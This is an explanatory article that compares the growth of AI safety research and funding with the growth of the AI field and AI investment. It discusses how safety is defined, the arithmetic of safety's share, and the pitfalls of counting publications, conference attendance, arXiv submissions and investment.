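# AI safety growth compared with the growth of the AI field and AI investment

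## What the comparison asks and how to calculate it

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Few people worked on it in the mid-2010s, and many more do now. The rest of AI also grew over the same years. More researchers build AI systems, they publish more papers, and companies and investors spend far more money on AI. Comparing the growth rates shows whether safety has become a larger or smaller part of AI.

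Nearly every count of safety work has risen. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, the yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts 329 papers at six leading conferences in 2019 and 1,521 in 2025. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched an overlapping set of conferences by keyword and found about 600 safety papers in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a much stricter definition and still found a rise from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025.

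Many people who follow the field still think safety is not keeping up. Researchers told Huo (2026), for *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, that the leading companies are racing to build more capable systems while safety falls behind. The British AI Security Institute writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that capabilities have advanced faster than several of the practices for managing risk. Stanford HAI concludes, in the same chapter that records the rise in papers, that responsible AI "is not keeping pace with the speed of AI deployment".

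These statements do not contradict the counts, because a count of papers measures how much safety work exists, while calling safety "behind" compares that work with something else, such as the size of AI research, the speed at which companies release products, or the danger of the systems themselves. Speakers often don't say which comparison they mean, and much of the disagreement about whether safety is growing comes from people assuming different ones.

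### Safety research and capabilities research

Capabilities research is work that mainly aims to make AI systems able to do more. It includes inventing better training methods, preparing data and training larger models.

AI safety in the narrow sense is work on preventing catastrophic or unintended behaviour by advanced AI systems. Its concerns include misalignment, where a system pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. In Silva's sample, 72% of the safety papers fell under interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training (training a model to behave as its developers intend).

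AI safety in the broad sense includes all of this plus robustness, fairness, explainability, privacy and related concerns. A bank that checks whether its credit-scoring model makes more mistakes about some groups of customers than others is doing safety work only in the broad sense. The AI Index counts papers in a similar category, Responsible AI, which covers privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety.

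Some work is hard to classify as safety or capabilities research, because a technique that makes a model more dependable can also make it more capable. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, gives one rule for such cases on its *Research Projects* page: it does not pursue research that improves safety only by improving a model's general capabilities.

Companies do most of the capabilities research at the leading edge and pay for it out of revenue and investors' money. They produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, according to the AI Index passage in OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Safety research has a more mixed set of employers and funders. Nearly 200 people from frontier companies, universities, governments and safety organisations attended a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the host,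 the safety research organisation FAR.AI. Frontier companies pay for their own safety teams. Governments pay for bodies such as the AI Security Institute, a directorate of Britain's science ministry, and charitable foundations support many of the independent groups.

The broad sense also counts spending by ordinary businesses that use AI. Stanford HAI reports that, in a survey by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, 41% of organisations with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI. That money goes on specialist staff, technical systems and legal services. Little of it would appear in a tally of grants to safety charities, so two totals for "safety spending" can include almost none of the same money.

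Inside a frontier company, safety and capability research also compete for the same chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a company divides all its compute, meaning its chips, data centres and electricity, among serving customers, capability research and safety research. In the model's full-speed scenario, capability research takes 50% of compute, safety research 5% and serving customers 45%. Gan chose these figures to illustrate a scenario and did not measure them at any company.

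### The safety share

The basic quantity in the comparison is the safety share:

s = S / A

S, the numerator, is the number of people, papers or dollars in AI safety. A, the denominator, is a measure of AI as a whole in the same year and unit. People are usually counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers count as one.

In Gan's scenario, safety's share depends on what A covers. Safety receives 5% of all the company's compute. If A covers only research compute, safety's share is 5 out of 55, or about 9%. Comparing safety directly with capabilities gives a ratio of 1 to 10. All three figures describe the same company at the same time, so readers need the denominator to interpret any of them. The available measures of AI as a whole differ in size by far more than these denominators do.

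Growth changes the share according to a simple rule. Suppose S grows by a fraction g in a year and A grows by a fraction h. Then

new share = S(1 + g) / A(1 + h) = old share × (1 + g) / (1 + h)

The share rises if g is larger than h, falls if g is smaller, and stays the same if the two are equal. This doesn't depend on the starting sizes of S and A, which is convenient because people often know growth rates better than totals.

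The same rule works over several years if growth is expressed as multiples. Silva's narrow count of safety papers grew about 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, while the total number of papers accepted at the ten conferences in the sample grew 2.9-fold, from 6,946 to 20,160. Dividing 38 by 2.9 gives about 13, which matches the rise in safety's share of papers from 0.5% to 6.4%. The 38-fold figure overstates safety's rising importance because it includes the growth of the conferences.

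In a hypothetical case with the opposite outcome, 1,000 people work on safety in a field of 100,000. The safety workforce grows by 21% a year and the whole field by 30%.

| Year | Safety researchers | Whole field | Safety share | Researchers outside safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1.00% | 99,000 |
| 1 | 1,210 | 130,000 | 0.93% | 128,790 |
| 2 | 1,464 | 169,000 | 0.87% | 167,536 |
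| 3 | 1,772 | 219,700 | 0.81% | 217,928 |
| 4 | 2,144 | 285,610 | 0.75% | 283,466 |
| 5 | 2,594 | 371,293 | 0.70% | 368,699 |

After five years, safety has more than two and a half times as many people as it started with. People working in it would remember those years as a boom, with new organisations, bigger conferences and many new colleagues. But safety's share of the AI field has fallen by 30%, and if both growth rates continued, the share would halve in a little under ten years.

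Subtracting one growth rate from the other doesn't give the growth rate of the share. The difference between 30% and 21% is nine points, but the share falls by 6.9% a year, since 1.21 / 1.30 is 0.931. The error is small when both rates are small, but it becomes serious in AI, where a measure may double in a year. Percentages also differ from percentage points. In the first year of the example, the share falls by 6.9%, which is only 0.07 percentage points.

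The last column of the table, the absolute gap between safety and everything else, is a poor test, though it makes striking charts. In the example the gap widens from 99,000 people to almost 369,000, but it would have widened under nearly any assumption. To keep it from widening in the first year, safety would have had to absorb all 30,000 newcomers to the field and so grow by 3,000%. When one group starts out a hundred times smaller than another, the gap keeps widening for years even if the small group grows much faster. Safety's share can therefore rise while the gap widens, so a widening gap doesn't show that safety is losing ground.

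Gan's scenario is the case in between. The company's compute doubles every six months, and 5% of it always goes to safety. After a year, safety compute, capability compute and the gap between them have all quadrupled, while safety's share is still 5%.

Writers sometimes calculate a single pooled share over several years, which can be useful when yearly counts are tiny but can't show a trend. Silva's six years contain 2,182 safety papers among 69,290, a pooled share of 3.1%, but the yearly share rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024.

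### Growth, share and sufficiency

People tend to use "is safety keeping up?" to ask three different questions: whether safety grew, whether its share of AI grew, and whether there is enough of it.

Whether safety grew depends only on S, and for published papers it grew under every definition above. Whether its share grew also depends on A, and the sources disagree. Stanford HAI finds that responsible AI papers made up around 8% of the total at four general AI conferences in 2025, and describes that proportion as flat since 2019. Chalkidis and Søgaard find that safety's share rose moderately, from about 9% in 2022 to about 12% in 2025. Silva's narrow category rose steeply from almost nothing. The periods and lists of conferences differ somewhat, but the definitions differ most, and narrow safety can easily rise steeply while the share for responsible AI as a whole stays flat.

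Judging whether there is enough safety work requires a standard for how much is needed, which neither S nor A provides. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, applies such a standard when it grades companies. Its summer 2026 index gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C overall, and both a D+ for existential safety, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (2026). The grades are based on policies, governance, risk management and disclosure, so a company could double its safety staff without changing its grade.

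Growth in safety research can also be compared, more roughly, with growth in reports of harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. Responsible AI papers at the six conferences rose by 19% over the same year. By Stanford HAI's figures, recorded incidents therefore grew faster than responsible AI research. This is weak evidence of a shortfall in safety research, because the database leans towards English-language media and prominent cases, and nobody knows how many papers it takes to prevent an incident.

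People also disagree about whether the need for safety work grows in proportion to the field. It may, because more models and more users create more ways for things to go wrong. But knowledge is easy to copy, so a reliable method for detecting deception in one model might work in a hundred others. A field that doubled in size would not then need twice as many people working to detect deception. If so, safety work could be adequate even as its share of the field falls.

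Gan's model illustrates the difference between safety's share of resources and whether that share is enough. In the model, safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers the risk from every later system. Half of the ordinary learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns, so raising safety's fraction of compute from 5% to 20% makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. The probability of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and 40% with a twelve-month pause in capability research, during which safety learning continues at its ordinary rate. Gan took both probabilities from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to them, so they are not evidence about the real danger. But they show how a company could keep safety's fraction of compute the same and still face very different risks depending on how fast it moves.

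### The milestones

Capability milestones, meaning widely noticed AI results or releases, complicate any reading of these trends. A famous result can draw newcomers into safety and also into AI generally, so a jump in S after a milestone says little until someone has checked what A did in the same period. The milestones that matter most for the years since 2015 are these:

- AlphaGo, March 2016: a program from Google DeepMind beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go.
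- GPT-3, mid-2020: a language model from OpenAI handled many different tasks after seeing only a few written examples.
- ChatGPT, November 2022: OpenAI gave the public a chatbot whose release Chalkidis and Søgaard treat as the dawn of generative AI.
- Reasoning models, from September 2024: OpenAI's o1 and its successors worked through long chains of intermediate steps before answering.
- Agents, 2025 and 2026: companies began to sell systems that carry out tasks with software tools, and by September 2026 NPR (2026) was describing systems that work for extended periods without human supervision.

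The dates mark public releases. Papers, grants and new jobs follow months or years later, and people inside the companies often knew of a result well before its release.

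## Deciding what counts as AI safety work

Calculating safety's share of AI research requires deciding which work counts as safety, and researchers decide this very differently. Silva compared the labels in *Whose Safety?* with those in *Mind the Gap!*, a 2026 study by Roytburg and Miller that covers many of the same conferences. Of the 4,317 papers in both studies, Roytburg and Miller labelled 1,882 as safety. Silva labelled only 27% of those as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and the rest as ethics. Most of the disagreement arises because Roytburg and Miller define safety to include robustness, uncertainty and all research on explaining models. Silva agreed with 81% of their ethics labels.

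### Three definitions in use

Toner and Acharya (2022) define AI safety work as technical research that aims to identify and avoid unintended behaviour in AI systems, which excludes legal, political and social research. Their brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looks for research in three areas: interpretability, robustness and reward learning. Robustness research deals with systems that usually work but fail in some circumstances, for instance when an attacker alters a few pixels of an image. Reward learning covers methods for teaching a system a goal that programmers can't easily write down, often through people's demonstrations or feedback. Toner and Acharya say that AI safety also includes other areas.

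Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue for a wider definition. They think tying safety to human extinction shuts out researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about the field's work, and makes people who doubt the extinction predictions resist safety measures. To show how varied the field is, they searched two databases for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers linked to 11 influential works. They kept 383 papers that focused on AI, gave the need for safe AI as a motive, and offered lessons beyond one application. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in training data. Some of this variety comes from the search terms, since "robust" is common throughout machine learning. The review also leaves out most preprints and online forums, where much of the work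 on extreme risks appears.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) go further and count any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. This definition still excludes research that isn't mainly about reducing harm, such as work on whether a government may legitimately hand a decision to a machine, or on how AI could improve political representation. They defend the definition partly on the practical grounds that a field's boundaries influence which experts policymakers listen to. That is a reason to organise the field broadly, but a count using this definition couldn't show whether work on catastrophic risk is keeping up with the growth of AI.

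Funders concerned with catastrophe have a narrower aim. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* supports early-stage projects and says most of its grants aim to reduce global catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has a fund with a similar aim. That fund supports technical research, governance and policy work, and capacity building, according to Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*.

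The funders' definition therefore overlaps with CSET's rather than fitting inside it. A proposal for licensing AI companies could count for the funders but not for CSET, while a paper on fooling an image classifier counts for CSET but probably not for the funders. A funder's dollar total and CSET's paper total thus cover different sets of work.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) defines technical safety research narrowly, as research on developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. Such research need not study a catastrophe directly. Of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's dataset, only 28 were mainly about controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Those papers come from academic conferences, and companies may publish a different mix. Delaney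 and colleagues classed 9 of 80 company papers as safety evaluations, which test models for dangerous capabilities.

### Six boundary cases

The table shows whether six kinds of work count as AI safety under CSET's technical definition, the wide definition in *AI Safety for Everyone* and the narrow definition. Funders publish their aims but seldom say whether individual cases count, so the last column mostly follows the rules Delaney et al. and Silva used to sort papers.

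| Kind of work | Technical | Wide | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Yes, as reward learning | Yes | Yes, if it improves the supervision of advanced models |
| Interpretability | Yes | Yes | Yes for a model's inner workings, no for explanations to people affected by a decision |
| Adversarial robustness | Yes | Yes | Yes for language models and agents, no for image classifiers |
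| Hallucination | Unclear: unintended behaviour, but outside the three areas | Yes, if safety is the motive | Mostly no, except work on honesty |
| Fairness | No | In part | No, with rare exceptions |
| Cybersecurity | Yes for attacks on AI models, no for AI as a security tool | Yes for attacks on AI models | Yes for attacks on language models and tests of hacking ability, usually no for AI as a security tool |

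Some research is counted as AI safety despite doubts about whether it belongs. Toner and Acharya included reward learning but found it an awkward fit, because much of the work aimed to make robots more responsive to individual users. Hallucination, in which a model confidently states something false, is similarly hard to classify because reducing it makes the model more accurate, which is also a goal of capabilities research.

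A single paper can address both fairness and safety. Silva found studies showing that filters for toxic language harm some groups, especially speakers of African American English. The filters are safety measures, but the researchers framed and published these studies as ethics research.

Cybersecurity includes protecting AI models from attack, using AI to protect other systems, and testing whether a model can break into networks. Some writers would not count even the first as AI safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm and ties it to settings without an adversary, so deliberate attacks would fall under security. That rule would remove the papers on red-teaming and adversarial robustness, which make up a quarter of the total, from Silva's count.

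### Units of counting

People who agree on a definition of AI safety work can still count it in different units. For example, a safety nonprofit might employ 60 researchers and 40 people in finance, events and administration, while a frontier company might have 50 full-time safety researchers and 200 engineers who each spend a tenth of their time on safety.

- Counting everyone at a safety organisation gives 100.
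- Counting everyone who does safety work, whoever employs them, gives 310.
- Counting fractions of people's time gives 130 full-time equivalents: 60 from the nonprofit, 50 full-time researchers at the company and 20 from the engineers' combined time.

The first count is the easiest to make from public staff lists, but it leaves out company teams and people working alone on grants. It also includes staff who do no research, which is reasonable only if the denominator includes support staff too. The second count gives an engineer who spends half a day a week on safety the same weight as someone who works on it full time. Full-time equivalents avoid both problems, but they require an estimate of how people spend their time. If the engineers began to spend a fifth of their time on safety, the third count would also rise to 150, while the other two would stay the same.

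Papers can also be counted in fractions. Toner and Acharya found eight groups of related papers, 15,197 papers in all, and checked a random sample from each group to estimate the share about safety. The estimates range from 62% to 96%. Multiplying each group's size by its percentage gives about 12,700 safety papers, or about 12,400 using the lower percentages in the brief's appendix for two of the groups. Silva instead dropped papers in which safety was a side note and counted the rest in full. This step also removed mistakes from a first screening, and it reduced 3,172 candidates to 2,182.

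### Methods that become ordinary engineering

The work covered by a fixed definition of AI safety can change over time. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers first developed it as a safety technique. It also makes models more helpful, so companies have a commercial reason to improve it.

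Counts of company safety research depend heavily on whether they include work on improving human feedback. Delaney and colleagues reviewed papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Improving human feedback accounted for 31 of the 80 safety papers, so leaving it out would reduce the total to 49. Counting every paper on human feedback indefinitely would make the safety total grow whenever companies improve their chatbots, while excluding such papers from a particular year onward would make the total fall even though nobody had stopped working. It is better to ask of each paper, in every year, whether it studies a safety problem or merely uses human feedback to build a better product.

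The mix of research described as "safety" also clearly changed. Interpretability and related work fell from 56% of Silva's safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and restricting models rose from 18% to 60%. The 2020 percentages are based on only 34 papers.

### Changes of label

On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and says the institute will not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, nevertheless said the institute's work "won't change".

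The government had described a wider remit in 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, as The Independent reported. In *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), a written statement made ten days after the renaming, Kyle said the new name reflected what the team had always focused on and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. He also kept risks from the models themselves within the institute's remit. Critics quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* thought the government was turning away from safety towards national security.

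An analyst who searches for organisations with "safety" in their names would no longer count the institute at all. A narrow count should hardly change, because the institute continued its work on weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous models. A broad count would exclude any bias research that the institute stopped, but include its new team on criminal misuse.

### Capability work presented as safety

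Labels can mislead in the other direction too. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title as a term for presenting capability improvements as safety progress. Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety.

Researchers tested how far benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, separate safety from capability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between the models. Then they checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, zero means there is no relation, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

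| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Resisting human-written attempts to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
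| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks are hard to tell apart from capability tests. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks have this problem. They suggest that people assume anything from a safety team is safety work, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe their projects in terms that appeal to funders. The assumption about safety teams could especially distort counts based on where people work.

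Using these correlations to define safety would give strange results. It would exclude the benchmarks for human preferences and for supervising advanced AI, though many catastrophe-focused researchers consider both topics central, and it would include most of the bias benchmarks, though narrow definitions leave bias out.

The correlations also describe benchmarks rather than studies, and a good study can use a flawed benchmark. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches the facts. Across different models it mostly reflects accuracy, with a correlation of 95.5%, but it can still show which of two techniques makes the same model better at judging its own confidence. Benchmark correlations are therefore useful for flagging claims that may be inflated, but they are a poor reason to drop a paper from the count.

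Silva later cited the argument as a reason to keep general reliability research out of the safety count, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) used it as a model for checking claims about AI capabilities. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), by Wang, Han and colleagues, qualified it. On a benchmark that tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work, the link with capability depended on the scoring method. Scores that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with a general knowledge test, while scores based only on recognising the safe records correlated at 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models tested, which shows that a strong correlation among so few models can disappear when more are added.

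*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) raises the more basic difficulty that a system's safety depends on the harm it could do. GPT-5 may count as less safe than the much weaker GPT-2 simply because it can help someone design a weapon.

### Keeping a definition fixed

A trend means little if the definition changes along the way. But a definition that never changes may miss new dangers, and Ren and colleagues argue that the list of safety problems should change as models improve. These rules allow for revisions without mistaking them for growth:

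1. Write the definition before counting, and include a ruling on each boundary case.
2. Apply the same version to every year. After a revision, recount the earlier years, or at least count one year both ways and publish both results.
3. Classify organisations and papers by the work itself. If an organisation changes its name, keep it under one entry and check whether its work has changed.
4. Publish subtotals for disputed topics such as human feedback and robustness, so that readers can add or remove them.
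5. Use the same unit throughout, and record how any fractions were estimated.
6. Save the list of everything counted. A major update to CSET's database changed the groups that Toner and Acharya had studied before their brief even came out, and they could only point readers to the closest matches.

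## Choosing a measure of AI as a whole

Even with a fixed definition of safety work, whether safety is growing as a share of AI depends on how AI is measured. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of AI publications rose by 6% and private investment in AI companies by 45%. A safety field that grew by 30% over that period would have grown faster than AI publications but slower than AI investment.

Each measure below covers only part of AI. A count of people working on AI safety is naturally compared with the size of the machine learning workforce, but estimates of that workforce are based on different evidence.

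### Publications

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and about 258,000 in 2024, roughly two and a half times as many. Software scans the titles and abstracts of English-language papers labelled as computer science in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. It looks for exact matches with a long list of research topics, adds papers that use closely related terms, and removes outliers.

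Dividing the number of safety papers by this total shows whether safety is becoming a bigger part of published AI research. The total for 2024 includes about 124,000 journal articles, 62,000 conference papers and 63,000 papers on preprint servers, where researchers post work before or without peer review. But thousands of these papers are about evolutionary computation, knowledge-based systems or robotics, and have little to do with the language models that most recent safety papers study.

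The total can also hide rapid growth in one part of the field. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) found about 13,000 papers on generative AI in 2023, and the next edition found about 34,000 in 2024. Some of that increase may come from changes between the editions, but it is far larger than the 6.3% growth in AI publications overall. Safety papers on language models could easily rise as a share of all AI papers while falling as a share of generative AI papers.

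The total omits some safety work because the software only examines computer science papers. For example, it misses articles on AI regulation in law journals, which a broad safety count might well include. The numerator would then contain papers that the denominator doesn't, so the result would not be a true share.

A bigger problem is that companies do much of the leading work without publishing it. Industry accounted for 11.5% of 2024 publications whose authors had a known affiliation. It contributed 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2022 and 6 in 2024. Stanford HAI notes that many industry labs now publish less often or disclose less. If companies stop publishing their capabilities research but keep publishing their safety research, safety's share of papers will rise even if nobody changes what they work on.

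The series has also changed source several times. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* used data from CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and gave 162,444 publications for 2010 and 334,497 for 2021. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* also used CSET data, but with different methods and underlying sources. It gave about 88,000 for 2010 and just over 240,000 for 2022, 1.1% more than in 2021. The count for 2021 had therefore dropped by almost 30% between the two editions, even though only the newer one included Chinese-language papers.

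A thousand safety papers in 2021 would be 0.30% of the older total and about 0.42% of the newer one. The trend is even easier to get wrong. Comparing the 2021 figure from the 2022 edition with the 2023 figure from the 2025 edition would wrongly suggest that AI research shrank by 27% in two years, even though ChatGPT was released and interest in AI soared during that time.

CSET still publishes its own series, which Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents for 2016 to 2024. CSET trained its software to recognise AI papers using the subject tags on arXiv, a large preprint server, and applies it only to papers with an English title or abstract. Many Chinese journals are missing from the underlying sources. The series isn't restricted to computer science, so it may suit a broad definition of safety better, but its figures shouldn't be joined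 to those from OpenAlex.

The count for the most recent year may be incomplete. Growth in the OpenAlex count slowed from 19.7% in 2023 to 6.3% in 2024, which could reflect missing records or a real levelling off in AI research. Databases can take until the middle of the following year to record a year's papers, and the 2024 records look less complete than earlier ones. No country was known for 39% of them, up from about 21% for 2023 in the previous edition, a rise Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the records. An analyst who can wait a year before using the latest figure should do so.

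### Conference attendance

Stanford HAI counted about 101,000 attendances at the main AI conferences in 2025, so a researcher who went to three conferences is counted three times. NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, had 26,380, and ICLR, another general machine learning conference, had 11,040.

Conference attendance gives a rough idea of how many people want to follow AI research closely. Attendance figures are available sooner than publication counts, and they include students and company staff who publish nothing. They are better evidence of interest in the field than of how much research it produces.

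The worst distortion comes from the pandemic, when conferences moved online and travel costs disappeared. The 2022 edition put total attendance in 2021 at 88,760, including 29,540 at ICML, which drew only 9,100 people in 2024. Stanford HAI explains that ICML had used the number of visitors to its online sessions as a stand-in for attendance. IROS, a robotics conference, let people watch its 2020 events for up to three months, which also raised its count.

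By these figures, conference attendance fell 17%, from 88,760 in 2021 to 73,260 in 2024. Almost any measure of AI safety would have risen relative to attendance over that period, because people had gone back to meeting in person. Starting the comparison in 2019 or 2022 avoids most of this problem, although many conferences still mix online and in-person attendance.

The list of conferences changes as well. The total for 2025 is 38% higher than the total that the previous edition gave for 2024, but part of the increase comes from three conferences that were not in the earlier total:

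- ACL, a conference on language processing, with 6,330 people
- ICCV, a computer vision conference held every other year, with 7,730
- IUI, a small conference on user interfaces, with 300

Without them, attendance grew by about 18%. It rose by a third at NeurIPS but fell at ICML and at CVPR, the other large vision conference.

### arXiv submissions

arXiv is attractive as a source because researchers post papers there within days of finishing them. Its monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years to reach 40,363 in September 2026, which is equivalent to growth of about 41% a year.

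These submissions come from every subject that arXiv covers, including physics and mathematics, so the total measures science in general. That total had already been growing for three decades, as Physics Today shows. A study of AI safety should instead use arXiv's AI and machine learning categories and count a paper listed in several categories only once.

Even those categories have become harder to interpret, because language models make papers much quicker to write. Singh (2025) describes how AI-written manuscripts have strained arXiv's moderation. A rise in submissions may now reflect faster writing as much as additional research. This affects safety papers too, so their share of all papers is less distorted than the total, but language models may not have increased both by the same proportion.

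arXiv has responded with rules that create breaks in the series. On 31 October 2025 it began to require proof of peer review for survey articles and position papers in computer science. The Decoder reports that such papers had never officially been an accepted type, and that moderators had previously let them in at their discretion. Ordinary research on AI's social effects was unaffected. Safety researchers write many surveys and position papers, so the rule may have reduced the safety count by more than the total.

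On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, Times Higher Education reported in November. The cap mainly affects people who submit often, and a co-author can sometimes submit in their place, so its long-term effect is hard to predict. Analysts who continue a series past October 2026 should mark the change and check whether safety's share moved suddenly that month.

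### Private and corporate investment

Private AI investment is money that venture capital firms and similar investors put into AI companies. Corporate AI investment also includes mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings. The economy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* takes its figures for both from Quid, a data company, and its private investment figures cover only companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013.

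| Year | Corporate investment ($ billion) | Private investment ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 14.6 | |
| 2014 | 19.0 | |
| 2015 | 25.4 | |
| 2016 | 33.8 | |
| 2017 | 53.7 | |
| 2018 | 79.6 | |
| 2019 | 103.3 | |
| 2020 | 221.9 | |
| 2021 | 360.7 | 145.4 |
| 2022 | 253.3 | 113.0 |
| 2023 | 201.0 | 104.3 |
| 2024 | 253.0 | 151.5 |
| 2025 | 581.7 | 344.7 |

Private investment is part of corporate investment, so it can't have exceeded $25.4 billion in 2015 or $33.8 billion in 2016. It must therefore have grown at least 13-fold between 2015 and 2025.

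These figures show how much outside money AI companies attract, and they suit claims about whether philanthropists or governments are keeping pace with investors. But they fluctuate widely. Corporate investment fell by 44% between 2021 and 2023, then almost tripled by 2025. If a safety budget had stayed the same throughout, its ratio to corporate investment would have risen by 79% by 2023, then fallen below its 2021 level by 2025.

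A few very large deals account for some of these swings. OpenAI's $40 billion fundraising in March 2025 equaled nearly 12% of the year's private investment. Of the 5,505 private deals in 2025, 28 were worth more than $1 billion. Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026) notes that interest rates and investors' moods also affect the totals. A three-year average is usually a better denominator than a single year's total.

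Investment figures from different editions aren't comparable either. The 2022 edition put private investment in 2021 at $93.5 billion and corporate investment at $176.5 billion. The 2026 edition gives $145.4 billion and $360.7 billion for the same year. Our World in Data explains that Quid keeps adding companies to its database, which sometimes raises the figures for past years. Comparing the 2022 edition's figure for 2021 with the 2026 edition's figure for 2025 makes private investment appear to have grown 3.7-fold, while the 2026 edition alone shows 2.4-fold growth.

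If the numerator is also in dollars of the same year, as with safety grants, inflation largely cancels out. If the numerator is a count of people or papers, the investment series should be in constant dollars. Our World in Data converts the private series to 2021 dollars using the US Consumer Price Index. This accounts for changes in consumer prices, but it can't show how much computing the money bought, because some important AI technology has become much cheaper.

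Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) gives a second series on private funding, from CSET, starting in 2016. Its world total includes only the countries that CSET covers, so it is too low. The series is still a useful check, because a conclusion that holds with Quid's figures but not with CSET's probably depends on which companies each one counts as AI companies.

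### Why investment is not research spending

People often set safety research budgets beside AI investment as though the second were a capabilities research budget. The two differ in several ways.

Investment is counted when a company receives money, while research spending is counted when the money is used. A start-up that raises $300 million in 2025 may spend it over three years, and much of it may go on sales staff, offices and serving customers. Many companies in the data do little AI research. The areas with the most private investment in 2021 were data management and cloud services, healthcare, and financial technology.

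Acquisitions are further still from research spending, because the buyer's money goes to the company's previous owners. Of the $72 billion in AI mergers and acquisitions that the 2022 edition recorded for 2021, about $49 billion came from just three deals:

- Microsoft's purchase of the speech recognition company Nuance, for $19.8 billion
- Siemens' purchase of Varian, which makes equipment for treating cancer, for $17.2 billion
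- Thoma Bravo's purchase of the security company Proofpoint, for $12.4 billion

None of that money paid for a research programme. Corporate investment more than doubled from 2020 to 2025, but this does not show that spending on capabilities research did too.

The figures also leave out much research spending. Our World in Data notes that the private series excludes companies' internal research, publicly traded companies and government funding. For example, it doesn't count the salary of an AI researcher whom Google pays out of its advertising revenue. It also omits China's government guidance funds, state-run investment funds that put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to Stanford HAI.

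Investment therefore overestimates research spending in some respects and underestimates it in others, and the errors don't reliably cancel. A ratio of safety grants to private investment validly compares two flows of money, but it doesn't measure how many dollars go to capabilities research for each dollar that goes to safety research.

### Capital expenditure and computing capacity

Capital expenditure, what companies spend on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, captures some of what the private series misses. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is as much as $740 billion, compared with the figure of about $410 billion for 2025 that Tom's Hardware reported earlier in the year.

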